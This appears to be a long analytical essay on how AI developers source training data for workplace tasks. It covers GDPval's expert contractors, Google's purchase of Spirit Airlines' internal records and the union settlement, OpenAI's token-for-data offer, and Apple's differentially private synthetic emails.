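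The contractors had to remove personal and confidential information before uploading anything. OpenAI pointed them to a ChatGPT tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" for advice on what to delete. Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer at Neal & McDevitt, told WIRED that OpenAI was trusting its contractors to decide what was confidential and was taking a great risk if they missed something. Contractors could also break non-disclosure agreements with former employers by uploading those employers' documents, even after scrubbing them. OpenAI declined to comment, according to the Indian news site Storyboard18.

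A contractor who follows these instructions carefully will leave the most sensitive files out of what OpenAI sees, and one who worries about being sued may leave out far more.

### The market for expert-made training data

A developer can check much of a model's code automatically by running it, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report about people training AI to do their old jobs, describes how developers therefore pay professionals to write down what good work looks like. One of them, a writer whom the report calls Katya, joined a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data. Several hundred people on the project were writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and detailed criteria for judging other answers. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. The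 managers did not tell Katya who the client was or what the project was for.

Mercor hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. Dermatologists could earn up to $250 an hour and poets up to $150. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (2026) cites Mercor's own site for average pay of $111 an hour and total payments of more than $4 million a day. If all of that money went on hourly pay, it would buy about 36,000 hours of work a day. Mercor has also said that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, so each would average a little over eight hours a week. This rough calculation relies on a company's promotional figures, but it suggests that many of these experts work part-time on the platform.

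Pay elsewhere is lower. Mercor's summary of salary data from job sites gives an average of $31 an hour for AI trainers in general. In December 2026, the AITraining.jobs live job board page, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, showed a median advertised rate of $50. Advertised rates don't show how many hours of work people get.

People who can start at short notice are also more likely to end up doing this work. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined, and Mercor later cancelled it. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with an induction 45 minutes after signing. She was unemployed and took it. Mint describes an automotive journalist who turned to this work after losing a job he had held for more than 20 years. Other contractors already have good jobs, including a doctor who told Fast Company that Mercor's hourly rate matched his salary.

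These accounts concern Mercor's workers, not the experts behind GDPval. But any project that buys expert work will have trouble recruiting people whose jobs leave them no spare time or whose employers forbid outside work. Someone who left an office job two years ago may also describe the work as it was before her colleagues started using chatbots. GDPval's entry requirements add another bias by excluding junior staff, who may need help with tasks an expert would no longer think to ask about.

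Training projects can distort the mix of requests even when the experts are typical. Dagens PS reports that experts write medical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make the model fail, then correct its answers. Such questions are useful for training because a model has little to learn from those it already answers well. But because they are chosen to expose the model's weaknesses, the resulting collection can't be used to measure how often business users make each kind of request.

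### How the tasks compare with business use

GDPval contains 30 tasks for each of its 44 occupations, so each occupation makes up 2.3% of the set. Real business use is much less even. Anthropic found in its September 2025 report on Claude's use that API customers used Claude more for coding and office administration than people on Claude.ai did, and less for education and writing. Coding made up about 44% of API traffic, compared with 36% on Claude.ai, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. GDPval would need about 19 coding occupations to match the API figure. It includes software developers, but most of its tasks are in sectors such as health care, retail, government and real estate. By January 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its API customers' use had become even more concentrated in a few tasks.

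The mix of tasks affects the overall result because the models' success varied by occupation and was highest on tasks that take an expert less than two hours. If business users mostly send coding tasks and short requests, GDPval's average is a poor estimate of how well a model serves them. A developer could give the tasks importance weights to match actual use. This seems feasible because Anthropic reports counts of business task types, even though it does not train on business users' conversations by default.

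But it isn't clear that a developer should copy how people use AI today. Logs contain only requests that people already think a chatbot can handle, and OpenAI deliberately covered areas where few people use AI yet. *JobBench* (2026), another set of workplace tasks, starts from what workers say they want to delegate. A dull monthly report might rank high on that list but add little to GDP and rarely appear in logs.

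Other tests of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) have the opposite bias to GDPval. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) mapped 43 of these tests onto US occupations and found most of the effort in programming. Management made up 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, although people do most of both on computers. The emphasis on programming is badly skewed relative to employment, but it looks less strange when compared with what businesses currently send to Claude.

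GDPval's public tasks tied for the widest coverage in that study, at 47.8% of the domains of work, or 11 of 23 job families. Much of the missing half is physical work, which OpenAI excluded on purpose. This also excludes the office work in those jobs. A roofer might use a chatbot to write quotes, but roofing would not pass the 60% test. Coverage is much lower at the level of individual tasks, where OpenAI counts 208 of 1,470 O\*NET tasks, or 14%, as covered by the 220 GDPval tasks.

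People also use chatbots for work outside their main occupation. In a survey of Claude users, Anthropic (2026) found that 23% of respondents were managers, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes this gap to managers using Claude for things other than managing, though the survey sample was not representative, which may explain part of it. If Anthropic is right, a dataset built by asking managers for typical management tasks will miss much of what they type into a chatbot. A dataset of typical legal tasks may likewise miss a lawyer's request for a spreadsheet formula.

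GDPval and work conversations overlap more in their types of output. Documents and reports were the most common product of work conversations in Anthropic's data, at 20%, and GDPval has many of them. Explanations (9%) and email drafts (7%) came next, but GDPval's focus on long assignments probably excludes most of those. Anthropic sorted these conversations by purpose, so they are not specifically the ones that business contracts protect.

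### One complete request and no follow-up

A GDPval prompt contains everything the model needs, and the model gets one attempt. Graders thought 89% of the public tasks were specified about as clearly as they would expect at work. So the prompts seem like realistic assignments to a colleague, but people often tell a chatbot much less at first and add the rest as they go.

OpenAI tested how GPT-5 handles vaguer requests by cutting the prompts to 42% of their length on average. The shorter versions left out details such as where to find a number in the files or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. However, the researchers chose what to remove, and a real user might leave out different details. A real user could also answer the model's questions.

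How much the single attempt matters depends on the product. In Anthropic's 2026 data, the median session that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork (its tool for longer office tasks) combined, but only one human prompt in Claude Code, its coding tool. Businesses that use the API also mostly hand over whole tasks, with 77% of their uses classed as automation in the September 2025 report. GDPval has no step where a user can ask for a correction, as the hospital administrator does after noticing the missing nurses, so its format is closer to automated business use than to an employee working in a chat window.

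### Selection by confidentiality

GDPval leaves out tasks that need personal information, a company's own software, conversations with other people, or extensive knowledge that nobody has written down. It gives all private individuals fictitious names. Handshake's contractors had to remove or anonymise confidential data, including internal strategy and details of unreleased products.

Firms have the strongest reasons to protect conversations about this material, but their contracts also exclude from training data thousands of harmless requests, such as those to shorten an email or tidy a chart. Purchased work can replace the harmless requests fairly well, but not the ones nobody may share, such as those about a merger plan. Importance weights do not help with these, because the purchased data has no similar examples to reweight.

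Scrubbing confidential details leaves some tasks intact. A nurses' rota, for example, poses the same scheduling problem after the names are replaced. But removing the unreleased product from a launch plan may remove what made the plan difficult. A model trained only on scrubbed files also gets no practice at handling secrets, such as keeping one employee's salary out of a summary for the whole team.

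Suppose, with invented numbers, that contractors can share tasks similar to 70% of a firm's requests, and that a model fails on 10% of those requests and 50% of the rest. A test built from the contractors' tasks will show a 10% failure rate, but the firm will experience 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% = 22%. A developer could measure this difference without seeing confidential files by asking firms to run the test on their own work and send back only the scores.

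## Spirit Airlines: licensing a company's internal records

In 2026, Google bought the whole archive of Spirit Airlines, an American low-cost carrier that had closed. Buying a closed company's archive gives a developer the drafts, arguments and abandoned plans that contractors are unlikely to think of submitting. Handshake's contractors, by contrast, choose which of their old files to upload and scrub them by hand.

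### The auction

In August 2025, Spirit entered its second bankruptcy in two years, and it stopped flying on 2 May 2026. About 17,000 people lost their jobs. The company then sold its remaining assets to pay its creditors, and on 14 August Google won the auction for its internal records with a bid of $10 million. Google said it would use the records to improve its products and AI models, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026). Mercor, which sells experts' work to AI developers, became the backup buyer at $7.5 million.

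The bids differed partly in who would remove the personal information. Google opened at $5 million and proposed that an outside firm do it. Mercor offered slightly more on those terms, or $7 million if it could take the raw data and clean it with its own tools. It later raised the second offer to $10 million, the same as Google's final price. CX Today's *Google’s Spirit Data Deal Raises $10MN Question* quotes a declaration filed on Spirit's behalf, which says the company also considered whether each bid came with a documented and acceptable cleaning process. Mercor's backup bid, for data already cleaned, suggests that it valued doing the cleaning itself at about $2.5 million.

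SiliconANGLE's *Google’s attempt to buy Spirit Airlines’ data might come unstuck* (2026) reported that a third company, Micro1, offered $12.5 million six days after the auction. Micro1 also sells training data. It proposed that Spirit's own advisers choose an ombudsman to protect privacy, and it excluded disciplinary files and anything about union bargaining. But its offer also covered roughly 16 million customer chat sessions that were not part of Google's purchase, so the two companies were bidding on different sets of data. The Next Web's *AI startup micro1 bids $12.5M for Spirit’s records* noted that courts rarely reopen a finished auction. The judge eventually approved Google's bid.

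### What was in the archive

The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) went through the list of assets that Spirit filed with the court in August. These are some of the larger items:

| Records | Number | Part of the August sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, from 80,000 accounts | 100 million | Yes |
| Microsoft Teams messages and other items | 500 million | Yes |
| OneDrive and SharePoint files | 37.7 million | Yes |
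| IT support tickets | 667,563 | Yes |
| Saved changes to the company's software | 372,585 | Yes |
| Crew pairings (sequences of flights worked by one crew) | 5 million | Yes |
| Employee records, from 1986 onwards | 175,658 | Yes |
| Customer profiles | 97.5 million | No |
| Customer chat sessions | 15.8 million | No |
| Recorded customer calls | 30.9 million | No |
| Survey answers from customers after a purchase | 1.4 million | No |

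The list also included board presentations, litigation files and successive drafts of contracts. Scripps News reported after the sale that Google was getting frequent-flyer information, but the August list left out the loyalty programme.

The size of the email archive is uncertain. A 157-page filing from November gave figures of about 1.9 billion emails from 91,000 accounts and 664 million Teams items, according to Infobae's *Google comprará datos de una aerolínea en liquidación para entrenar IA* (2026), which relied on a summary by the travel publication Skift. The email count is 19 times the August figure, which some news reports still used after the judge approved the sale.

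Either way, Google paid very little per item. If it had bought only the 100 million emails, they would have cost ten cents each. At OpenAI's valuation of $391 for an average GDPval task, the same $10 million would pay for about 25,600 tasks. Each would include a clear request and a finished piece of work, whereas Google still has to pay to clean Spirit's files and find the useful work in them.

### Removing names but keeping links

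De-identification means removing or changing details so that a record no longer identifies a particular person. The August agreement required the firm that de-identified Spirit's data to do so "while preserving referential integrity across the data set". This means that an identifier in one record that points to another record must still do so afterwards. For example, a support ticket carries the staff number of the employee who opened it, and the ticket must still link to that employee's record.

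Suppose a crew scheduler called Ana Ruiz opens a ticket because the scheduling program drops flight attendants who have swapped shifts. She emails a developer, who fixes the program, and the next schedule is correct. If the cleaning firm replaces Ruiz's name with a new random ID in every record, nobody can tell that the person who opened the ticket also wrote the email. Using P4821 for her everywhere also removes her name, but the records still show that P4821 opened the ticket and emailed P0937, who fixed the program.

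Buyers want complete, connected records because a model can learn from them which action led to which result. Unconnected emails would mostly teach it how office workers write. The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* argues that agents doing multi-step work need records like these and that developers cannot get them by scraping the web. HotHardware's *Google Scavenges The Corpse Of Spirit Airlines To Train AI* gives the same reason for keeping the links between emails, tickets and code.

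The links also make it easier to work out who P4821 is. Someone with the cleaned crew records might know from an old photo that a certain flight attendant worked a certain flight. If four attendants were on board, she must be one of four codes. A second photo, from a flight months later with three different colleagues, leaves only one code. Everything else in the archive under that code can then be traced to her, including messages unrelated to either flight. If the firm had used a fresh code in each record, the two photos would have revealed almost nothing new. The firm can shift dates or merge unusual job titles to make such matching harder, but this also makes the records less accurate.

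Even a perfectly anonymous record may be confidential, as the flight attendants' union argued in its objection to the sale. For example, a memo on how the airline planned to handle wage talks is still sensitive with every name removed.

The August agreement also raised an awkward question about who would supervise the cleaning, because it let Google designate the firm, pay it and comment on its methods. Alan Chapell, a privacy lawyer quoted by PPC Land, pointed out that Google was telling courts and regulators elsewhere that search data is almost impossible to anonymise. Google had an interest in making that claim, because it had been resisting orders to share the data with competitors. But the search dispute does show how much very cautious cleaning can remove. The European Commission found that Google's first proposal for sharing anonymised searches removed between 90% and 100% of the unique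 queries. Rare records are the easiest to trace to a person, but removing them also removes the tail of the distribution.

### The dispute and the settlement

The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA filed its objection within days of the auction. Its lawyers wrote that the privacy protections were for consumers, although most of the data being sold came from employees. The agreement relied on a Californian privacy standard that, according to the objection quoted by Gizmodo, "was built for customers". The sale excluded customer profiles and chats but included time cards, payroll records and tax forms, as Hindustan Times reported in *Spirit Flight Attendants Fight Google’s Data Bid for AI*. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), lawyers at EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief supporting the union, made a similar criticism in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*.

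The union wanted employees' confidential information removed, or at least protected as well as customers' information, but it did not try to stop the sale. Judge Sean Lane postponed the hearing from August to September, and further delays moved it to November. Unions for pilots, mechanics and other airline workers joined the objection in the meantime.

On 8 October, 121 members of Congress, led by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Steven Horsford, wrote to the heads of Spirit and Google. According to IBTimes UK's *Over 120 US Lawmakers Urge Google*, they asked the companies to exclude employee records, time cards, payroll data and any Microsoft 365 content with information about flight attendants. Jason Ambrosi, president of the pilots' union, warned that airline staff would stop reporting their own mistakes if they could no longer trust that the reports would stay secret. The Straits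 Times' *Lawmakers raise alarm at Google plan to acquire Spirit Airlines data* reported that a court-appointed privacy ombudsman had recommended approval three days before the letter, provided that passengers' personal information was excluded.

The flight attendants' union withdrew its objection on 9 November after Google accepted new terms:

- Spirit leaves out medical records, drug and alcohol tests, disciplinary files, performance reviews, payroll, grievances, identity documents and data from safety programmes.
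- A company called Tonic AI removes identifying details from the rest, under an international standard (ISO 27559) that the union considers stricter than the one Spirit had planned to use.
- An independent reviewer, chosen in consultation with the unions, checks the result.
- Google may not try to re-identify anyone, and must treat the data as confidential and process it in a secure environment.
- Google may withdraw if the cleaning shrinks the data by more than 8%.

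Several accounts report these terms, including *Google Accepts Privacy Safeguards for Spirit Data* (Vasile, 2026), *Google agrees to addition privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale* (Shepardson) and *Google Wanted Spirit Airlines Data* (HeadTopics, a copy of a WIRED report). Judge Lane approved the sale on 17 November and found that the cleaning procedures complied with data protection law, according to *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026).

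The 8% limit gives Spirit's estate a reason to delete as little as possible, since heavy deletion could lose it the sale. The independent reviewer is meant to counter that incentive. Neither the limit nor the reviewer can guarantee that nobody will ever match the codes to people. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that someone always finds a way to connect the data once others copy, license or steal it. The August agreement allowed Google to pass the cleaned data on to others if they accepted the same restrictions. None of the published terms mention differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what is published.

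### From archive to simulated workplace

Google has not explained in detail how it will use the records. Smalley cites experts who expect the records to help train agents for professional tasks. Developers often train agents by having them practise in a simulated workplace, and could use an archive like Spirit's to build one roughly as follows.

The developer sets up copies of the office programs, such as email, the ticket system and the code store, and loads them with the records as they stood on one morning. It gives the agent a task that an employee received that day, such as the ticket about the missing flight attendants. The agent can search old messages and read and change the code, but it can't see anything from after that morning, because the later emails contain the answer. When the agent finishes, the developer scores the result, and training reinforces the steps that led to high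 scores.

Software repairs are the easiest to check because Spirit's archive includes the results of automated tests, so the developer can see whether the agent's repair passes the tests that the real repair passed. The developer can also compare the agent's budget presentation with the one Spirit's staff made, but a different presentation may be just as good or better.

A harder problem arises when the agent does something the employee did not do. Suppose Ruiz emailed the developer straight away, but the agent first asks her manager which attendants swapped shifts. The archive has no reply because nobody asked that question, so another language model has to play the manager and invent one. The records can make the reply more realistic, since they show how this manager usually wrote and what he knew at the time, but from this point on the agent is practising on synthetic behaviour.

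### What the records recover

For some business users, the archive comes close to the real work. A hospital administrator who asks which night shifts lack cover has a similar problem to an airline scheduler who has to fill a gap in a crew. The archive preserves the schedule, the messages about the gap and the eventual solution, at the size and messiness of a real company. Spirit's employees also left out much of the necessary information because their colleagues already knew it, unlike GDPval's experts, whose requests contained everything the model needed.

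That last quality is also a drawback. An employee might write to a colleague, "Can you send the July fuel numbers before the call?" The colleague knows which numbers and which call. Someone asking a chatbot for help with the same problem has to attach the spreadsheet and explain what she needs, so the wording and the amount of context differ. People also ask chatbots for things they would rarely ask of a colleague, such as explaining a formula for the third time or shortening an email, so the archive contains finished emails without the requests to shorten them.

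Spirit kept its customer chats and calls out of Google's purchase. These were the records most similar to an assistant's logs, because people asked for help in their own words, received an answer and reacted to it. Leaving them out was sensible for the passengers' privacy, but it means that the sale recovers very little about how people behave when they ask a service for help. Some employees may have used chatbots at work in Spirit's last years, but PPC Land's detailed account of the asset list mentions no logs of such conversations.

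The archive shows more about how colleagues behave with one another. Teams messages record people asking again, correcting each other and giving up, but they may not treat a chatbot the same way. Someone who notices a mistake in her manager's figures may correct it tactfully or keep quiet, and she has no reason to do either with a chatbot.

Spirit's archive contains no preference labels in the usual sense, because nobody at the company compared two answers from an assistant. An AI developer could try to create some from revisions. If a programmer revised a proposed code change after a colleague reviewed it, the revised version could count as the preferred answer and the first version as the rejected one. The developer could pair successive contract drafts in the same way, but a contract may change because the other side had more bargaining power, in which case the later draft is worse for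 the airline. The supply is also small. Spirit's list has 43,170 proposed code changes with their review threads, and if each produced one pair, they would amount to 3% of the comparisons that Meta bought for Llama 2.

A personnel manager may well ask a chatbot for help with a warning letter, a grievance or an employee's sick leave, but the settlement also requires Spirit to leave out these subjects, among others. Purchased archives are therefore missing much the same material as contractors' uploads.

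All of this is inferred from the contents of the archive. To learn whether the archive is a good substitute, Google would have to train one model with Spirit's records and one without, then ask business customers whose logs it is not allowed to use to compare them. It has published no such test. The strongest argument for the purchase may be that the records would help Google serve customers that resemble Spirit. Two days before the auction, Google's cloud division signed a five-year agreement with the airline Ryanair that covers fleet operations and maintenance schedules.

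### A market supplied by failed companies

Spirit's sale is a large example of an existing trade. SimpleClosure, a company that winds up failed startups, helps them sell their old code, chats and emails to AI developers, according to Kobie, who covered the auction for ITPro. WIRED describes the trade in work files and emails as a new, multibillion-dollar industry. One commentator quoted by PPC Land thought that Spirit's archive was worth three to five times what Google paid, and that Mercor should have bought it and resold it to several developers. He was guessing, but Micro1's late offer suggests that the records could sell for more than $10 million.

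Most companies that sell their archives have closed, because a healthy company has trade secrets to protect and employees who might leave. The records on the market therefore over-represent businesses in trouble. Spirit's last years of email presumably contain a lot about cost cutting and its two bankruptcies, and an agent trained to reproduce the company's decisions would learn some bad ones. A developer could select only tasks with a clearly good outcome, such as a repaired program, but would then lose many of the judgments that managers find difficult.

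A hundred million emails also tell less about business in general than the number suggests, because they come from one business. Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often office emails ask for a spreadsheet. If a share ρ of the variation between emails is due to differences between companies, then n emails from one company are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

emails drawn from companies at random. With ρ at 5%, a hundred million emails from one company are worth about 20. And that assumes that chance picked the company, whereas bankruptcy picked Spirit. For this purpose, a thousand small archives from SimpleClosure's customers would be far more informative than one huge archive, although they would represent startups and not hospitals or banks.

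Meta, unlike Spirit, was still operating when it set out to record its own employees' keystrokes to train AI. It paused the programme after they objected. Such recordings would have filled some of the gaps in an archive of emails, because keystrokes can show the sentences an employee deleted and where she searched before writing. They might also have captured her conversations with a chatbot. But the recordings might not have been typical of office work, since Meta is a technology company and people who know that their employer is recording their typing may work differently. Spirit's unions were still there to object, although The Next Web contrasts the two cases by noting that Meta's employees could revolt while a dead company has nobody left to do so.

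### People who did not agree to the sale

Like the missing users, Spirit's former employees had not agreed to let their words train AI. They wrote their messages to run an airline, and Spirit sold the messages after most of the employees had lost their jobs. According to the union's president, Sara Nelson, Spirit still owed flight attendants holiday and sick pay when the union objected (Hong, 2026, *‘Adding insult to injury’*). The archive presumably also contains emails from suppliers, lawyers and officials who never worked for Spirit.

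While Spirit was flying, Microsoft could not train Copilot on conversations that employees had through their work accounts. But that contractual rule restricts the software supplier, so the employer, or whoever is selling its assets, can still offer its own records to somebody else.

Google has responded that it does not want information about individuals. It said in October that an independent firm would exclude or de-identify all personal information before Google received anything. Spirit, which had creditors to pay, promised a certificate that the data complied with privacy law. An unnamed executive quoted in WIRED's report offered a broader defence, saying that people should think of the abundance AI can bring.

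These answers are reasonable on privacy, especially after the November settlement, which Ari Ezra Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, called "a pretty good outcome" for the employees. But these answers do not address an employee who objects to her work being used to train AI even if nobody can connect it to her. The promise of general abundance does not resolve her objection, because nobody asked her permission. Waldman also mentioned a simpler alternative, banning the sale of such data altogether.

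The settlement depended on a union with lawyers and political allies. "Without our union, there would have been no one to speak for workers," Nelson said, according to Vasile. Workers at a startup that sells its chats through SimpleClosure will rarely have a union. The flight attendants' union now plans to ask other airlines for data protection clauses in their labour contracts and has begun discussing legislation with state politicians.

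### Paying customers for their own conversations

Instead of licensing another company's records, a developer can offer its own business customers incentives to share their data. In 2025 OpenAI was offering some API accounts a free daily allowance of tokens if they agreed to share their inputs and outputs for training. Unlike Spirit's archive, this data contains actual requests to a model in the customers' own wording, along with the replies and any follow-ups.

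The offer is likely to attract customers who value the tokens more than secrecy. A student building an app, a researcher running public test questions or a startup with little money may accept happily. A hospital or a bank would probably refuse, since the saving is tiny compared with the harm of exposing a patient's or client's information. OpenAI has published no breakdown of who accepted. If this guess is right, the customers who share their data ask less sensitive questions than those who don't, and giving more weight to a hobbyist's medical questions will not make up for the missing questions from hospitals.

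Offering free tokens up to a daily limit also changes the data, because some accounts will run large batches of prompts that they would never have paid for, and those prompts will look like demand. The developer could reduce this effect by counting customers instead of tokens, as OpenAI did when it capped prompts per customer for InstructGPT.

The person who accepts may also not be the person whose words OpenAI receives, because many API customers run products for their own users. If the owner of a homework app ticks the box, OpenAI receives the pupils' questions and the owner gets the tokens. The owner would need to tell the pupils and ideally let them refuse, which would create a smaller consent gap in the data OpenAI had paid for.

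## Apple: synthetic messages checked against devices that opted in

OpenAI uses its token offer to persuade customers to share real conversations, while Apple has tried to learn what people write about without receiving their writing. Apple's AI features, called Apple Intelligence, summarise emails, rewrite text and make pictures on iPhones, iPads and Macs. In April 2025, Apple described a substitute for its users' data in a research post, *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*. Apple said at the time that it did not train its foundation models (the general models behind these features) on any of its users' private data or interactions.

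### From invented emails to totals

The method for emails works like this:

1. A language model writes a large set of messages on many topics, without access to anyone's email. Apple's example is "Would you like to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30AM?"
2. Apple turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. Messages with a similar language, topic and length get similar numbers.
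3. Apple sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics.
4. Each device computes embeddings for a few of its owner's recent emails and finds the synthetic message closest to them.
5. The device sends back a noisy report of the closest match. The emails stay on the device.
6. Apple adds up the reports to see which messages the devices picked most often.

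Apple then uses the totals to plan the next round. If the tennis message has one of the highest totals, Apple can write a similar one about soccer and add it to the next set. Over several rounds, the collection should come closer to the subjects people write about. Apple can use it to train or test models.

For email summaries, emails are almost as good as requests to a chatbot, because everyone who asks for a summary makes the same request and only the email changes. Emails are less informative about a rewriting tool, because users ask for different things, such as a shorter message or a friendlier one.

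### The poll for image prompts

Apple uses a simpler method for Genmoji, a feature that makes a custom emoji from a short description such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". It asks randomly chosen devices whether they have seen a particular fragment of a prompt. A device may answer truthfully, or it may randomly name a different fragment or report no match. Apple receives the answer without an IP address or anything else that links it to an account.

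Apple uses the poll to learn which prompts are popular, so it can check whether a new model handles them well. Unlike the emails, these are real requests in the users' own words. But the approach doesn't work for long texts, presumably because two people rarely write the same email.

### Differential privacy and epsilon

Adding noise is necessary even though the messages are synthetic and the real emails never leave the device. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) calls the belief that synthetic data is inherently private a "common and dangerous misconception". For example, if one synthetic message mentions a rare illness and exactly one device reports it as the closest match, anyone who can trace that report learns what the owner has been writing about.

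Differential privacy limits this risk. McMillan, Talwar and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering*, give the standard definition. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data. A procedure A is differentially private if, for every set of possible results R,

P(A(D) is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in R) + δ

The parameter epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. With ε at 0, the results don't depend on anyone's data, so they are perfectly private but useless. With ε at 1.1, changing one person's data can make a result at most about three times as likely. The second parameter, δ, allows a tiny amount beyond this limit, and some methods don't need it.

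In the central form of differential privacy, a company collects everyone's true answers and adds noise to the totals. In the local form, each device adds noise to its answer before sending it, so the company never holds the true answers. Apple chose the local form for its analytics, according to MacRumors' *Here's How Apple Improves the iOS and Mac User Experience* (2017), and Apple's description of the Genmoji poll also fits the local form. Apple uses the same systems to set the noise for emails.

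The simplest local method is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. Each person follows a random rule that sometimes makes them give a false answer, so nobody can be sure that any one answer is true.

### An illustration with a million devices

The following numbers are invented. A company asks a million devices whether their owners have used a certain phrase. Each device sends the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer otherwise.

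A device whose owner has used the phrase is three times as likely to answer "yes" as one whose owner has not, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If the company initially put the chance that a particular owner had used the phrase at 1%, a "yes" from her device raises it to only about 3%.

The total is much more informative. If a share p of owners have used the phrase, the expected share of "yes" answers is

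y = ¾p + ¼(1 − p) = ¼ + p/2

The company can reverse this to estimate p as 2y − ½. The standard error of the estimate is

2 × √(y(1 − y)/n) ≈ 2 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.09 percentage points

The expected estimate for a phrase used by 1% of people is about 11 standard errors above zero, so the phrase is easy to detect. For a phrase used by 0.05%, or 500 people, the expected estimate is only 0.6 standard errors above zero. A phrase that nobody uses would get an estimate at least that high more than a quarter of the time.

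The local form, in which each device adds noise to its own answer, produces an error equivalent to about 870 people. If the company collected the true answers and added noise only to the total, the same ε would require noise of only one or two people.

Apple says it sets the noise so that it can't discover a term unless hundreds of people use it. This is hard to interpret without knowing how many devices Apple polls, and its post gives neither that number nor ε. In the example, a phrase would need about 2,600 users to be three standard errors above zero. In a poll of 10,000 devices with the same rule, about 260 users would be enough, but they would make up 2.6% of everyone asked.

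Privacy losses also add up with each report a device sends. If a device answered the same question ten times with fresh noise each time, the ratio of 3 could grow to 3^10, or 59,049. A choice from a long list of messages is also harder to protect than a yes or no. With 1,000 messages and ε at 1.1, a device using the simplest form of randomised response would report its true match only 0.3% of the time. More efficient schemes exist, but Apple has not said which one it uses for emails.

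### What the totals recover

The email method recovers common topics, languages and lengths, and to some extent style. If the hospital administrator emails her staff about uncovered night shifts, her phone might match the email to a synthetic message asking who can work on Thursday. Apple could learn that many people write about covering shifts, but not that her rota left out two part-time nurses.

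The totals contain no preferences between answers, because no device reports which of two summaries its owner liked better. They also don't show what the owner did after reading a summary, such as opening the full email because the summary had missed the point.

Apple could in principle use noisy reports to measure preferences. If a million people compared the same two summaries and 58% preferred the first, randomised response would estimate that share with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. This would suit general questions, such as whether people want shorter summaries, but everyone would have to judge the same pair or the same kind of choice. Apple has not described such a poll. Other researchers have used differential privacy to generate whole prompts and preference pairs from private conversations.

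Apple has also published no test of how closely its synthetic emails match real ones, or of how much they improve a model. When it introduced its third-generation foundation models in 2026, Apple reported that in-house graders preferred the smallest model to its predecessor on 45.6% of prompts and the predecessor on 23.3%. Synthetic data was only one of several training sources, and Apple had changed much else, so the gain can't be credited to the emails.

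### Messages the model never writes

Apple's method closely resembles Private Evolution, a published algorithm that also alternates between generating synthetic examples and selecting those closest to real data. Sivakanth Gopi of Microsoft Research, who co-invented Private Evolution, spoke at Apple's 2025 privacy workshop about *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs*. McMillan and Talwar of Apple analysed the algorithm with Zhou. The version they studied adds noise to the totals rather than on each device, so their results concern the general approach and not Apple's system.

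They first asked why the algorithm works. The embeddings in their experiments have 768 numbers each. Matching a collection of real texts in even 128 dimensions could require about 2^128 times as much data to halve the error. But when a language model rewrites a text, most of the variation falls along only about 15 directions. If real texts also vary mainly in those directions, the algorithm has a much smaller space to search. In the worst case, halving the error in 15 dimensions would still take 2^15, or about 33,000, times as much data.

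This reliance on the language model is also the method's first limit. McMillan and colleagues give an example in which the real data lies directly above the first synthetic point, but the model can only move points left or right. The algorithm never gets closer, however many rounds it runs. If the model moves points upwards a little, the algorithm can reach the real data, but it needs more rounds.

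As Apple describes the method, each device reports which synthetic email is closest to its own emails but not how close. A large total for one message could therefore come from many good matches or many bad ones. Suppose the model can change the sport in an invitation but never writes in Welsh. A phone full of Welsh emails would still have a closest match, perhaps an English message about tennis, and its report would add to that message's total.

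### How rare content disappears

Apple describes the loss of rare prompts as a privacy guarantee, and it is one for a person with an unusual secret. But the same noise also hides harmless requests that few people make and the vocabulary of small professions. Reducing the noise would recover more of these rare prompts but weaken everyone's privacy.

Choosing the most popular messages can remove much larger groups, even without noise. McMillan and colleagues imagine real data in two separate clusters, one with 70% of the people and the other with 30%. The algorithm starts with two synthetic points in the larger cluster and one in the smaller, which is about the right proportion, and generates two variants of each. Votes are split within each cluster, so the four variants in the larger one get 17.5% each and the two in the smaller one get 15% each. Keeping the top three removes the smaller cluster,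 and it may never return if the model can't generate variants in one cluster from points in the other.

A collection with thousands of messages would probably keep a group as large as 30%, but smaller groups face the same problem. The researchers therefore account for the distances between candidates, so that the selection covers separate clusters instead of filling up with near-copies. They proved that this finds every cluster above a certain size if the first set of messages includes one fairly near each cluster. On medical abstracts and Reddit conversations, their version covered more of the real data than the older versions when the noise was low, but had no consistent advantage when the noise was high.

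Other versions handle low totals differently. *PrE-Text* (Hou, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), designed for text on people's devices, subtracts a fixed threshold from every total, which removes the least popular messages. *POPri* (2025) argues that discarding low-scoring messages wastes information, and uses the scores to train the language model that writes the messages. Whatever the selection rule, training repeatedly on synthetic data can shrink the tail further.

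### Who takes part

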